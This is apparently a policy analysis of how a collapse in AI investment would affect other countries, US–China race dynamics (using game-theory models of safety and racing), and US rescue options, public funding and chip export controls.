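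European Union countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier. If they put 1% of that into AI, they would spend €3.8 billion a year, more than the total value of the European public AI contracts that Stanford HAI counted from 2013 to 2024. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe also raised $7.7 billion of venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the 2024 total, but OpenAI raised about five times as much in a single round that year.

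Bego expects a crash to give some smaller countries what she calls a "second-mover advantage". Investors might lose interest in expensive frontier models and favour cheap open ones, and governments that had built few data centres could buy compute and hire engineers for less. But she accepts that the largest companies might buy the cheap equipment and hire the best staff. AI chips lose value faster than the fibre-optic cables left over from the telecommunications bust, so a country that waited several years for a bargain would get outdated equipment.

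Bego's argument is convincing for specialised military systems. Software that helps a drone recognise a target can run on far less compute than a frontier model needs, and a government at war will not stop buying it because AI shares have fallen. The evidence that defence money would lead to frontier AI is much weaker. Bego leaves artificial general intelligence out of her analysis and describes her conclusions as speculative. For American officials, the more likely result is that more countries will have useful military AI but few or none will catch up at the frontier.

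### Exposure and ability to continue

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. "Exposure" covers money, customers and technology. "Ability to continue alone" means continuing without American companies, chips or new models.

| Group | Exposure to an American collapse | Ability to continue alone | What would probably continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | High, through AI shares, foreign tenants and chips | Low for frontier AI, despite strong finances | Investment in foreign developers, some data centres |
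| European Union and France | Moderate to high, because most planned money is private | Low for frontier AI, moderate for smaller models | Public computing centres, Mistral if it can raise money |
| United Kingdom | High, because American companies promised most of the investment | Low for frontier AI | Publicly funded supercomputers and research |
| Japan | Moderate, through chips and SoftBank | Low to moderate | Subsidies for chips and domestic models |
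| India | Moderate, through chips and foreign capital | Low for frontier AI, good for adoption | Models for Indian languages and public services |
| South Korea | Very high, through chip exports and tax revenue | Moderate, the strongest in this table | National models, probably on a smaller budget |
| Taiwan | Very high, through chip exports | Low to moderate | Support for chip makers, smaller models |
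| Countries buying military AI, including Israel and Ukraine | Low to moderate | Moderate for specialised systems, low for frontier AI | Drones, targeting and intelligence software |

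## Whether one country's slowdown leads its rival to slow

If American AI development slowed, Chinese leaders could slow too, carry on as before or hurry to take the lead. Losing funding, chips and American research might slow China whatever they decided. But their choice would depend on what they want from AI and what they expect the United States to do next. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can show which facts would change that choice, though it cannot predict it.

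### Two simple games

Suppose each country chooses whether to race or slow without knowing what the other will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race while the other slows. In a trust game, each would prefer that both slow, perhaps because it fears that a race would end in disaster. The table gives invented payoffs for one country, where higher numbers are better.

| This country | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
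|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Slows | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. If only the United States slowed, China's payoff would rise from 2 to 4, and China would have no reason to slow.

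In the trust game, a country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to slow. If it puts that chance at p, slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Slowing is the better choice when p is more than one half.

If scarce finance reduces the payoff from racing by c, then racing in the prisoner's dilemma yields 4 − c against a rival that slows and 2 − c against one that races. Slowing is the better choice in both cases if c exceeds 1. In the trust game, slowing is better when 1 + 3p > 2 + p − c, or p > (1 − c)/2, where p is the chance that the rival slows. If c is 0.4, that chance only has to exceed 30%.

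A collapse that hit only American finance would leave China's payoffs unchanged. Suppose c is 1.5 for the United States and zero for China. The United States then slows in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, China keeps racing and gets 4. In the trust game, China still slows only if it puts the chance that the United States will slow above one half, but its leaders can see that the United States cannot afford to race. If they expect that to last, they slow too, because slowing gets China 4 and racing gets it 3. Whether the collapse leads China to slow could therefore depend on what Chinese leaders want.

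A subsidy equal to c cancels the cost, but a smaller one may be enough to make racing the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a subsidy of 0.6 would cut a cost of 1.5 to 0.9, and racing would again be the better choice. If both countries lost private finance and only China's government replaced it, China would race while the United States slowed. A government could spend the money on other things, so a subsidy cancels the cost only if the government would rather spend it on AI.

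### Rivals, knowledge and care

Countries choose how carefully to develop AI as well as how fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

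The model also includes enmity, e. When e is 0, a team does not mind who builds a safe AI first, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit cut, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

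s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce care. A high μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
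|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 40% with a lead of 0.6 and 80% with a lead of 0.2.

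An AI investment collapse could raise or lower this risk. If bankruptcies left two hostile teams instead of five, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 50% in the case where no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. But if American progress slowed and China came closer, American developers would take less care with the work they could still afford.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for that worry. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind explained unsafe development better than a general willingness to take risks did. Volunteers in a game are a poor stand-in for governments, but the result makes it harder to assume that a country losing its lead would become more cautious.

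### Newer models of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival's choice. Models from 2025 and 2026 add repeated choices, ordinary profits from AI and copying between rivals.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries face each of the simple games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace people in most mental work. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. If one country races and the other does not, the careful country still has a chance x of being first. If either races, both suffer a shared danger, written here as d. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

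(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > d

and otherwise a coordination game, which works like the trust game. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.25, the left side is 1.5. A danger of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a danger of 2 makes joint restraint stable.

Their repeated version is more useful for judging a collapse, because in it countries also earn ordinary returns from AI before anyone builds AGI. Let p be the chance that nobody builds AGI in a given round. Joint restraint is stable if careful development earns more per round than racing alone by at least (1 − p)/p times the net gain from racing. When the danger is 1, that net gain is 0.5, so careful development must earn 0.5 more per round if p is 50%, but only about 0.06 more if p is 90%.

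Ordinary profits therefore matter most when AGI seems far away. A worldwide collapse would probably reduce the returns to racing and might also convince governments that AGI was further off. Both changes would encourage countries to slow. This is the best theoretical reason to expect China to slow alongside the United States, but it applies only if China's returns fall too. Abraham and colleagues also find that a country still wants to race if it believes its rival will.

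*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a pause on superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins. In the last column, the leader is far enough ahead to stay in front if it pauses while its rival races, though it could still lose the race.

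| Harm from losing control (benefit of a safe win = 1) | Two equal states | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 4 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

American critics of slowing AI development fear that the leader will pause while the follower races. Here, the follower races because it has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. If its fear of disaster grows enough, it stops racing.

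These results should be treated with some caution. A state that "pauses" in the model can still win, so pausing is closer to very careful development than to stopping. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, but much of their evidence comes from American polls and Western governments and is of little help in judging whether that fear is rising in Beijing. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

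*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not. At risk levels in between, either can happen. Under restraint, the leader gets some distance ahead of what is safe and then pauses, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Both hold back only after that. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, China would slow after it had caught up, not when the United States first paused.

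In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because firms in the first model can respond to what they see. That assumption is more realistic, since American and Chinese developers watch each other's releases for years. Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that development costs nothing, which is less realistic. Expensive finance could therefore affect the outcome only by making firms less patient, which would favour racing.

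A follower can also slow without deciding to, because a slower leader gives it less to learn from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) divides a follower's progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader. In its model, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. It would need only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. The model's inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 81% is not a measurement of China's dependence on American work.

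### Which game fits

The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains, then disputes, the view of the race behind the argument "if we don't build it, China will", which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing from the assumptions usually used to support it. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race could provoke a war between great powers or end in loss of control. They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

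*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, an American slowdown would remove one of China's reasons to hurry. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

However, shared danger does not always produce restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the danger does not affect competitors' decisions, because a disaster hurts everyone no matter who causes it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this happens when the rival is already racing. A country then faces the same danger whether it races or not, so the danger gives it no reason to stop. It would have a reason only if stopping made a disaster less likely.

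Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) separates people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world from those who expect humanity to lose control of it. The first belief tends to make the rivalry a prisoner's dilemma, and the second a trust game. A third group expects AI to replace a lot of human work without overturning the economic or military order. Someone in that group has less reason to care which country is first, and might slow development simply because AI was no longer profitable.

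Chinese policy on adoption fits this third view best. If that policy reflects what Chinese leaders believe, a fall in Chinese returns would slow China more than an American slowdown would.

### What China wants from AI

Most of the measurable goals in official Chinese texts are about using AI. The State Council's 2025 "AI+" policy sets a 2027 target for AI agents and devices and a target of more than 90% penetration by 2030, but no date for reaching AGI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be oriented towards applications, but in the same speech he called for mastery of advanced chips and basic software.

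Kyle Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but care more about using it widely than about reaching AGI. China already has much of the machinery for using AI in industry. It had about 2.03 million factory robots in 2024, compared with about 394,000 in the United States, according to CSIS.

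China's support for open-weight models also suggests that its government does not think arriving first will decide everything. If it did, it probably would not let companies give their best models to foreign rivals. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the chair's statement at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai endorsed international open-source development. But free models also help a company that is behind win users, so Chinese developers might become more secretive if they took the lead.

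There is good evidence that China also wants to reach the frontier. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI+" policy supports basic research and new model designs as well as adoption. Chinese rules on public AI services require security assessments for some products, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that the rules do not cover research or internal use. They therefore do little to stop a company from training a more powerful model.

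Chinese company leaders are more explicit. Alibaba's Wu Yongming has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. He has also announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Companies pay for most Chinese frontier research, so as long as they have the money to fund it, their aims matter at least as much as the government's.

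Adoption and frontier research can also support each other. CSIS suggests that productivity gains could later help China improve its models and infrastructure. China could emphasize factories in 2026 and still make a serious attempt to lead in 2030.

Statements of intent help show what an organisation is telling its own people to do. A published adoption target affects how officials choose projects and how their superiors judge them. But leaders also speak to impress people whose support they need. Wu needs investors, Liang needs researchers, and American officials may need money from Congress, as DARPA's leaders did when they warned of Japan.

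China's stated aim is weaker evidence of what it would do if circumstances changed than of its current plans. Chinese leaders chose to emphasise adoption while the United States led and restricted their access to chips. They may prefer adoption, or they may have decided they could not take the lead at the frontier. If American progress stalled, the lead would be easier to take, and they might want it more.

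Spending is harder to fake than a speech, but its purpose can be unclear. The Nvidia chips that ByteDance and Alibaba tried to buy for South-east Asia, for example, could have trained frontier models or served customers. Better signs of a focus on frontier models would be a growing share of Chinese compute going to very large training runs and a decision to stop publishing the strongest models.

### A race between countries or companies

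Many American officials speak as if the United States were obviously in a race with China. In a clip played on the Brookings programme, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as AGI gets closer.

Chan thinks the idea of a race oversimplifies the relationship, and says American developers spend enormous amounts on compute because they are competing with each other to reach AGI first. David Edelman, a former White House official, partly agrees. He told Brookings that Americans often use the race to justify policies they have already chosen, but that the idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

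*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much competition among three developers could speed up AI development. When the developers race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three adopted the same limit on the share of compute they put into research, this would take 69 months. If only one adopts the limit, the others also slow down, but by less than they would under a common limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because Gan sets the strength of the competition so that racing developers put half their compute into research.

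If American companies are mainly racing each other, a Chinese slowdown would do little to slow them, but an American investment collapse that hit them all could slow them regardless of what China did. Chinese developers also compete fiercely with each other, so they might keep spending to beat domestic rivals even if American companies stopped.

The United States and China can be rivals without setting each other's pace in AI development. The best evidence that China's pace depends on America's is that Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. There is much weaker evidence that Beijing would choose to slow down because Washington had. Japan and the European Community did not choose to slow down when the United States did in the late 1980s, though they had less reason to fear the technology.

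Chinese leaders would also ask why the United States had slowed. They might find a slowdown caused by lack of money easier to believe than a promise to slow, because a developer that cannot pay for compute cannot secretly train a larger model. But such a slowdown would not show that Americans wanted to slow. If Chinese leaders expected the race to resume as soon as investors returned, they would have good reason to use the time to catch up.

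## American rescue, public funding and export controls in a downturn

If AI investment collapsed, the US government could replace some of the lost money and change which chips American companies may sell to China. These decisions affect each other, because a chip maker that loses American customers will look for foreign ones. The government could help it either by spending public money or by letting it export more.

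### What the government could do

The most direct help the government can give is a loan or a backstop, which is a promise to cover a lender's losses if the borrower fails. Suppose a data-centre company can borrow $10 billion only at 18% a year, about what investors wanted from CoreWeave in late November. With a full guarantee it might pay 6% and save $1.2 billion a year. If the company has a 30% chance of failing, and its chips and buildings would then sell for 40% of the debt, taxpayers can expect to lose 0.3 × 0.6 × $10 billion, or $1.8 billion. The government could charge a fee to cover this loss.

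Washington already has ways to lend. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the power. The Federal Reserve can lend in an emergency if the Treasury secretary approves and the programme is open to many firms. In 2020 it promised to buy corporate bonds, and companies were selling bonds again before it had bought any. It eventually bought only about $14 billion. A similar promise might end a freeze in financing just as cheaply if panic had caused it. But the 2020 programme mainly covered borrowers with good credit ratings, so repeating it would help Alphabet more than CoreWeave.

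The government can also buy shares. In August 2025 it converted roughly $11 billion of subsidies and grants into a stake of almost 10% in the chip maker Intel, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. The credit-rating agency Fitch said the deal gave Intel more cash but did little about weak demand for its chips.

The price the government pays for a stake determines how much of the benefit goes to existing shareholders. If it pays $5 billion for new shares in a company valued at $20 billion before the investment, it gets 20% and the existing shareholders keep 80%. That is a large gift to them if the company would otherwise have failed. The government was much tougher on the insurer AIG in 2008, when it took almost 80% of the company in return for rescuing it.

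Defence and research contracts are smaller. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic spent about $200 million on compute and infrastructure every two days in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon also requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, but much of that was for drones and other vehicles. Contracts to use existing models bring in revenue but may not fund the development of better ones.

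Public compute gives researchers access to chips without putting money into a particular developer. Since January 2024 the National Science Foundation has run a pilot that offers academics computing time from public agencies and companies. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a much larger project, Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

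In a glut, the government could rent chips instead of waiting for new ones. At the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour, 100,000 Nvidia B300s would cost about $6.3 billion a year, or half that if rents halved. They would supply roughly a tenth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Lighter regulation costs the Treasury little, but it can move losses to other people. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026), an opinion article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, cites two examples. In the summer, the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important rules. On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Two months earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress not to give AI developers "a blank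 check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

| Tool | Who bears the loss if it fails | What it mainly preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees | Taxpayers, who take over the lenders' risk | Data centres and lenders' money |
| Equity stakes | Taxpayers, who get their money back only after lenders do | The company, and shareholders' wealth unless the price is low |
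| Defence and research contracts | Taxpayers, if the work is poor | Research, if the contract pays for it |
| Public compute | Taxpayers, if the chips stand idle | Research and some existing data centres |
| Lighter regulation | Bond buyers, electricity customers, neighbours or victims of accidents | Data-centre construction and future profits |

### From OpenAI's backstop to Nvidia's boardroom

Americans were arguing about a rescue well before shares fell. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government backstop could make AI chips cheaper to finance. Within hours she withdrew the word "backstop", saying it had muddied her point. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others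 would replace any that failed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. But nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. A 35% credit on all capital expenditure by the large cloud companies in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost $72 billion. Much of that spending would probably not have qualified, but tax relief could still cost far more than the contracts developers have received so far.

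Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman was discussing a different arrangement, in which OpenAI would give the government 5% of its shares and other leading developers would do the same. The public would share in the profits, and OpenAI would receive no cash. But the government would then own part of a company it might later have to decide whether to rescue.

In October, Treasury Secretary Bessent was still dismissing the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk to the economy (Ruberry 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A month later he was helping to persuade Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive.

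Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal that also raised security concerns. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman said the directors did not intend to reinstate him. Five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Trump had campaigned for Huang's return, and Vice-President JD Vance, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helped make the case to the board.

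Trump gave economic and strategic reasons for wanting Jensen Huang back as Nvidia's CEO. Hürriyet Daily News' *Why Trump wanted Jensen Huang back as Nvidia CEO* reports that he worried about the stock market and about a Chinese company hiring Huang. "Jensen could take the next plane to China," Trump told CNBC, according to Outlook India's *'He's A National Treasure'*. Trump also had a financial interest, as he held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia investments at the end of 2025.

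Nvidia's market value rose by $952 billion on the day it announced Huang's return, Common Dreams (2026) reported. The company had just made a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion, so it did not need a rescue in the usual sense. The intervention cost taxpayers nothing directly, and the immediate benefit went to shareholders. A reporter at the news site Axios nevertheless called it "a de facto bailout of the AI industry".

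That description makes more sense if Huang's return affects how much Nvidia lends and invests. An opinion article in Hindustan Times argues that the AI build-out depends on Nvidia's finances as well as on share and bond markets. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, had promised to be "disciplined and selective" about deals, while investors expected Huang to keep making them. But shares soon started falling again, and the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds kept rising. Huang's return may have helped Nvidia's customers, but it did not make other investors more willing to fund them.

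The day after the announcement, Trump said he had considered taking a federal stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late". Mint found no evidence of a decision or of earlier talks. Nvidia's rise of about 31% implies that the company was worth roughly $4 trillion, so a 10% stake would cost about $400 billion at the market price. In August 2025 Bessent had ruled out a stake, saying Nvidia did not need financial support, and it still does not.

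The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports criticism of the intervention from both parties. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to investigate it. They could also refuse to fund a rescue, which would leave Trump more dependent on existing loan programmes, regulators and personal pressure.

### The permitting bill

Congress has passed one measure that critics call a bailout, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reports that Trump was expected to sign it.

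The permitting reform bill shortens environmental reviews for energy and infrastructure projects, including wind and solar farms, gas pipelines and power lines. It also requires data centres to pay for the new power generation and transmission they need, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. The bill gives AI companies no cash or loan guarantees.

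Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer base their case on a distinction between overt and covert bailouts that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. An overt bailout gives a company money or guarantees its debts, while a covert one helps through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition, in a way that hides who benefits.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's best evidence is the clause on electricity costs. They write that it does not require data centres to pay in advance. Utilities only have to get "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover the cost from the data centre's owner or operator, which is often a shell company with few other assets.

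Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for a data centre and plans to recover the cost at $50 million a year for 20 years, ignoring interest. If the owner fails after three years, $850 million remains unpaid. A guarantee from a rich parent company could cover that, but one from the shell company probably could not. The utility would then have to find another customer for the power, take the loss or raise other customers' bills. How well the clause protects households will depend on which assurances regulators accept as reasonable.

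Calling the whole bill an AI bailout goes too far. Energy companies and trade unions had wanted faster permits for years, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who co-wrote the bill, supports it as a climate measure. Senator Ed Markey, who also campaigns on climate change, voted against it and called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centres. Faster permits would mainly help projects that open several years from now, so a developer that runs out of cash in 2027 would get little from them.

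### Whether a lost lead could be recovered

The best argument for public support is that the United States might not be able to regain a lead it had lost. China, for example, kept the market share it gained during the solar slump. In an AI downturn, researchers would move to other jobs and companies would stop building data centres and chip factories, while Chinese developers would keep working with public money. Because chip factories take years to build, American companies could be short of compute long after investors returned.

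The strength of this argument depends on whether American research would stop or only slow down. The illustrative equation for Chinese progress, which uses invented values, starts with Chinese models 8 index points behind American ones. If American progress halved and China's own work continued, the gap would shrink to about 1 point and stay there. If American progress stopped, Chinese models would catch up in about 10 months, or in 16 months if China's own work also halved. A government that wanted to stay ahead would therefore need to keep a good deal of frontier research going, but would not need to save every developer or bring back the boom.

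Google and Meta could probably continue some of that research without help, so Sacks's point about five developers is a good argument against rescuing a single company. The argument is weaker if a collapse hits all five at once, because investors would be unlikely to fund replacements.

Opponents of a rescue worry first about moral hazard, the risk that people gamble more when they expect someone else to cover their losses. AI companies are already closely tied together. The International Monetary Fund counted 14 deals since 2023 involving about $300 billion in equity investment and $650 billion in debt, according to the conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz. Nvidia has disclosed up to $118 billion in potential losses on guarantees. If lenders believed Washington would rescue companies with enough ties to others, they would have less reason to check whether the next deal was sound.

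Horowitz argues in an opinion article that lenders and investors should take the losses if AI revenue does not cover the borrowing. He warns that "national security cannot become a blank check" for companies that borrowed too much. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2026) objects to government stakes because they would concentrate more power in Washington.

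Critics on the left agree about the investors but want more regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders says the wealthy owners of technology companies should pay for any rescue. Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, said that Nvidia and Huang had been "deemed too big to fail" and complained that there were no rules for such interventions. Both statements are political opinion, but the lack of rules is also a practical problem, because a company cannot plan around a policy that depends on how well its chief executive gets on with the president.

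Public support might also keep weak firms in business. After the Intel deal, Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that governments tend to put more money into companies they have already invested in. A failing developer with public backing could then keep using chips and researchers that would otherwise have gone to a better one.

Walter Bagehot, the 19th-century British journalist, thought central banks should lend freely in a crisis, but at high interest rates and only against good collateral. These terms help separate sound companies caught in a panic from bad businesses, because a sound company expects to recover and can accept them. AI companies' chips would be weak collateral because they lose value quickly and would be worth even less in a glut. Data centres with power connections and signed contracts from profitable customers would be better collateral.

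Rivalry with China can also serve as a pretext, as fear of Japan did for DARPA in the 1980s, and AI companies have much more to gain than DARPA did. The government could test a company's claim by asking whether it would accept terms that serve the national interest but hurt its shareholders, such as giving up most of its equity or opening its research to government staff. A company that wanted only cheap loans would have a weaker claim.

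### Keeping researchers and chips at work

The US government has already saved a company's operations without saving its shareholders. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the government put in about $50 billion and a new company took over the best factories. The old shareholders lost their investment, but taxpayers still lost about $11 billion on the rescue.

Under a similar plan for an AI developer, the government could lend the company enough to pay staff and rent compute during bankruptcy, while a court sold it or gave it to its creditors. The government would have to act faster than it did with General Motors, because researchers, unlike car factories, can leave within days. Buyers would also want the trained models, so officials would need to check who was bidding. Washington's November rule removed a general control on exports of the most advanced models' trained parameters,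 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but the United States can still review foreign takeovers on security grounds.

Paying for research directly would cost less than supporting share prices. Employing 3,000 researchers at $500,000 each would cost the government $1.5 billion a year. Renting 100,000 B300 chips as well would bring the total to about $7.8 billion a year, which is roughly what the large cloud companies spend on capital expenditure in three and a half days. Some of the rent would still go to the chips' owners and their lenders, but the government would pay the market price for something it used.

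A programme of that size would preserve skills and many experiments, but it would not match a leading developer. Renting as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost more than $50 billion a year at November prices. The best-known researchers also earn far more than $500,000. If the goal were to stay at the frontier, the government would probably have to combine public compute with bankruptcy loans for one or two of the strongest developers.

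Loan guarantees for new data centres would be a worse use of money at that point, because the country would already have idle chips and too few people and companies able to pay for them. Guarantees make more sense for power lines and chip factories, which take years to build and which the industry would need again if investment returned.

### How a glut would affect chip exports

Lost American orders would put chip makers under pressure to sell more to China. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, so a 10% fall would cost it about $46 billion a year. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, roughly the same amount.

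The US government also has a financial interest in these sales. In August 2025 Trump said Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from advanced chips sold to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). He asked for 25% when he agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 that December.

More chips would be especially useful to China if its government kept funding AI. Take the developer that could afford 100 units of compute but could get only 60. Suppose a crash leaves it with money for 70 units at the old price. If Washington then relaxed its controls and chip prices fell by 30%, the developer could buy 100 units, two-thirds more new compute than before the crash, despite having less money.

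### The rules and recent sales

American companies may not sell their newest AI chips, Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin, to China. Since January 2026, Washington has considered H200 sales under a policy that caps the computing power a company may send to China at half of what it has sold to American customers in the same type of chip. If American purchases of a chip fell by 60%, the cap on sales to China would also fall by 60%, so the rule would become stricter in a downturn unless officials changed it.

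The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that the November rule's licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia also covers Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies' data centres. A similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved organisations, so Washington could also decide how many surplus chips go to the Gulf.

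The rule's limits on remote access to compute may take a few months to have their full effect. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February, to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January and could still revise the rule, The National Law Review notes.

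Recent legal chip sales to China have been small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October, about 2% of its revenue, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It has stopped selling H200s in China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports that Beijing had restricted H200 purchases even when Washington allowed them. American permission alone would therefore not bring back the whole market.

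Illegal sales are harder to count. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang acknowledged to members of Congress on 1 December that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules. The day before, Nvidia had announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use software that can track its chips' location.

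### What Congress may add

Lawmakers began moving three export bills into the annual defence bill in July, and Beijing protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Both houses must still pass the defence bill and the president must sign it before the export bills become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

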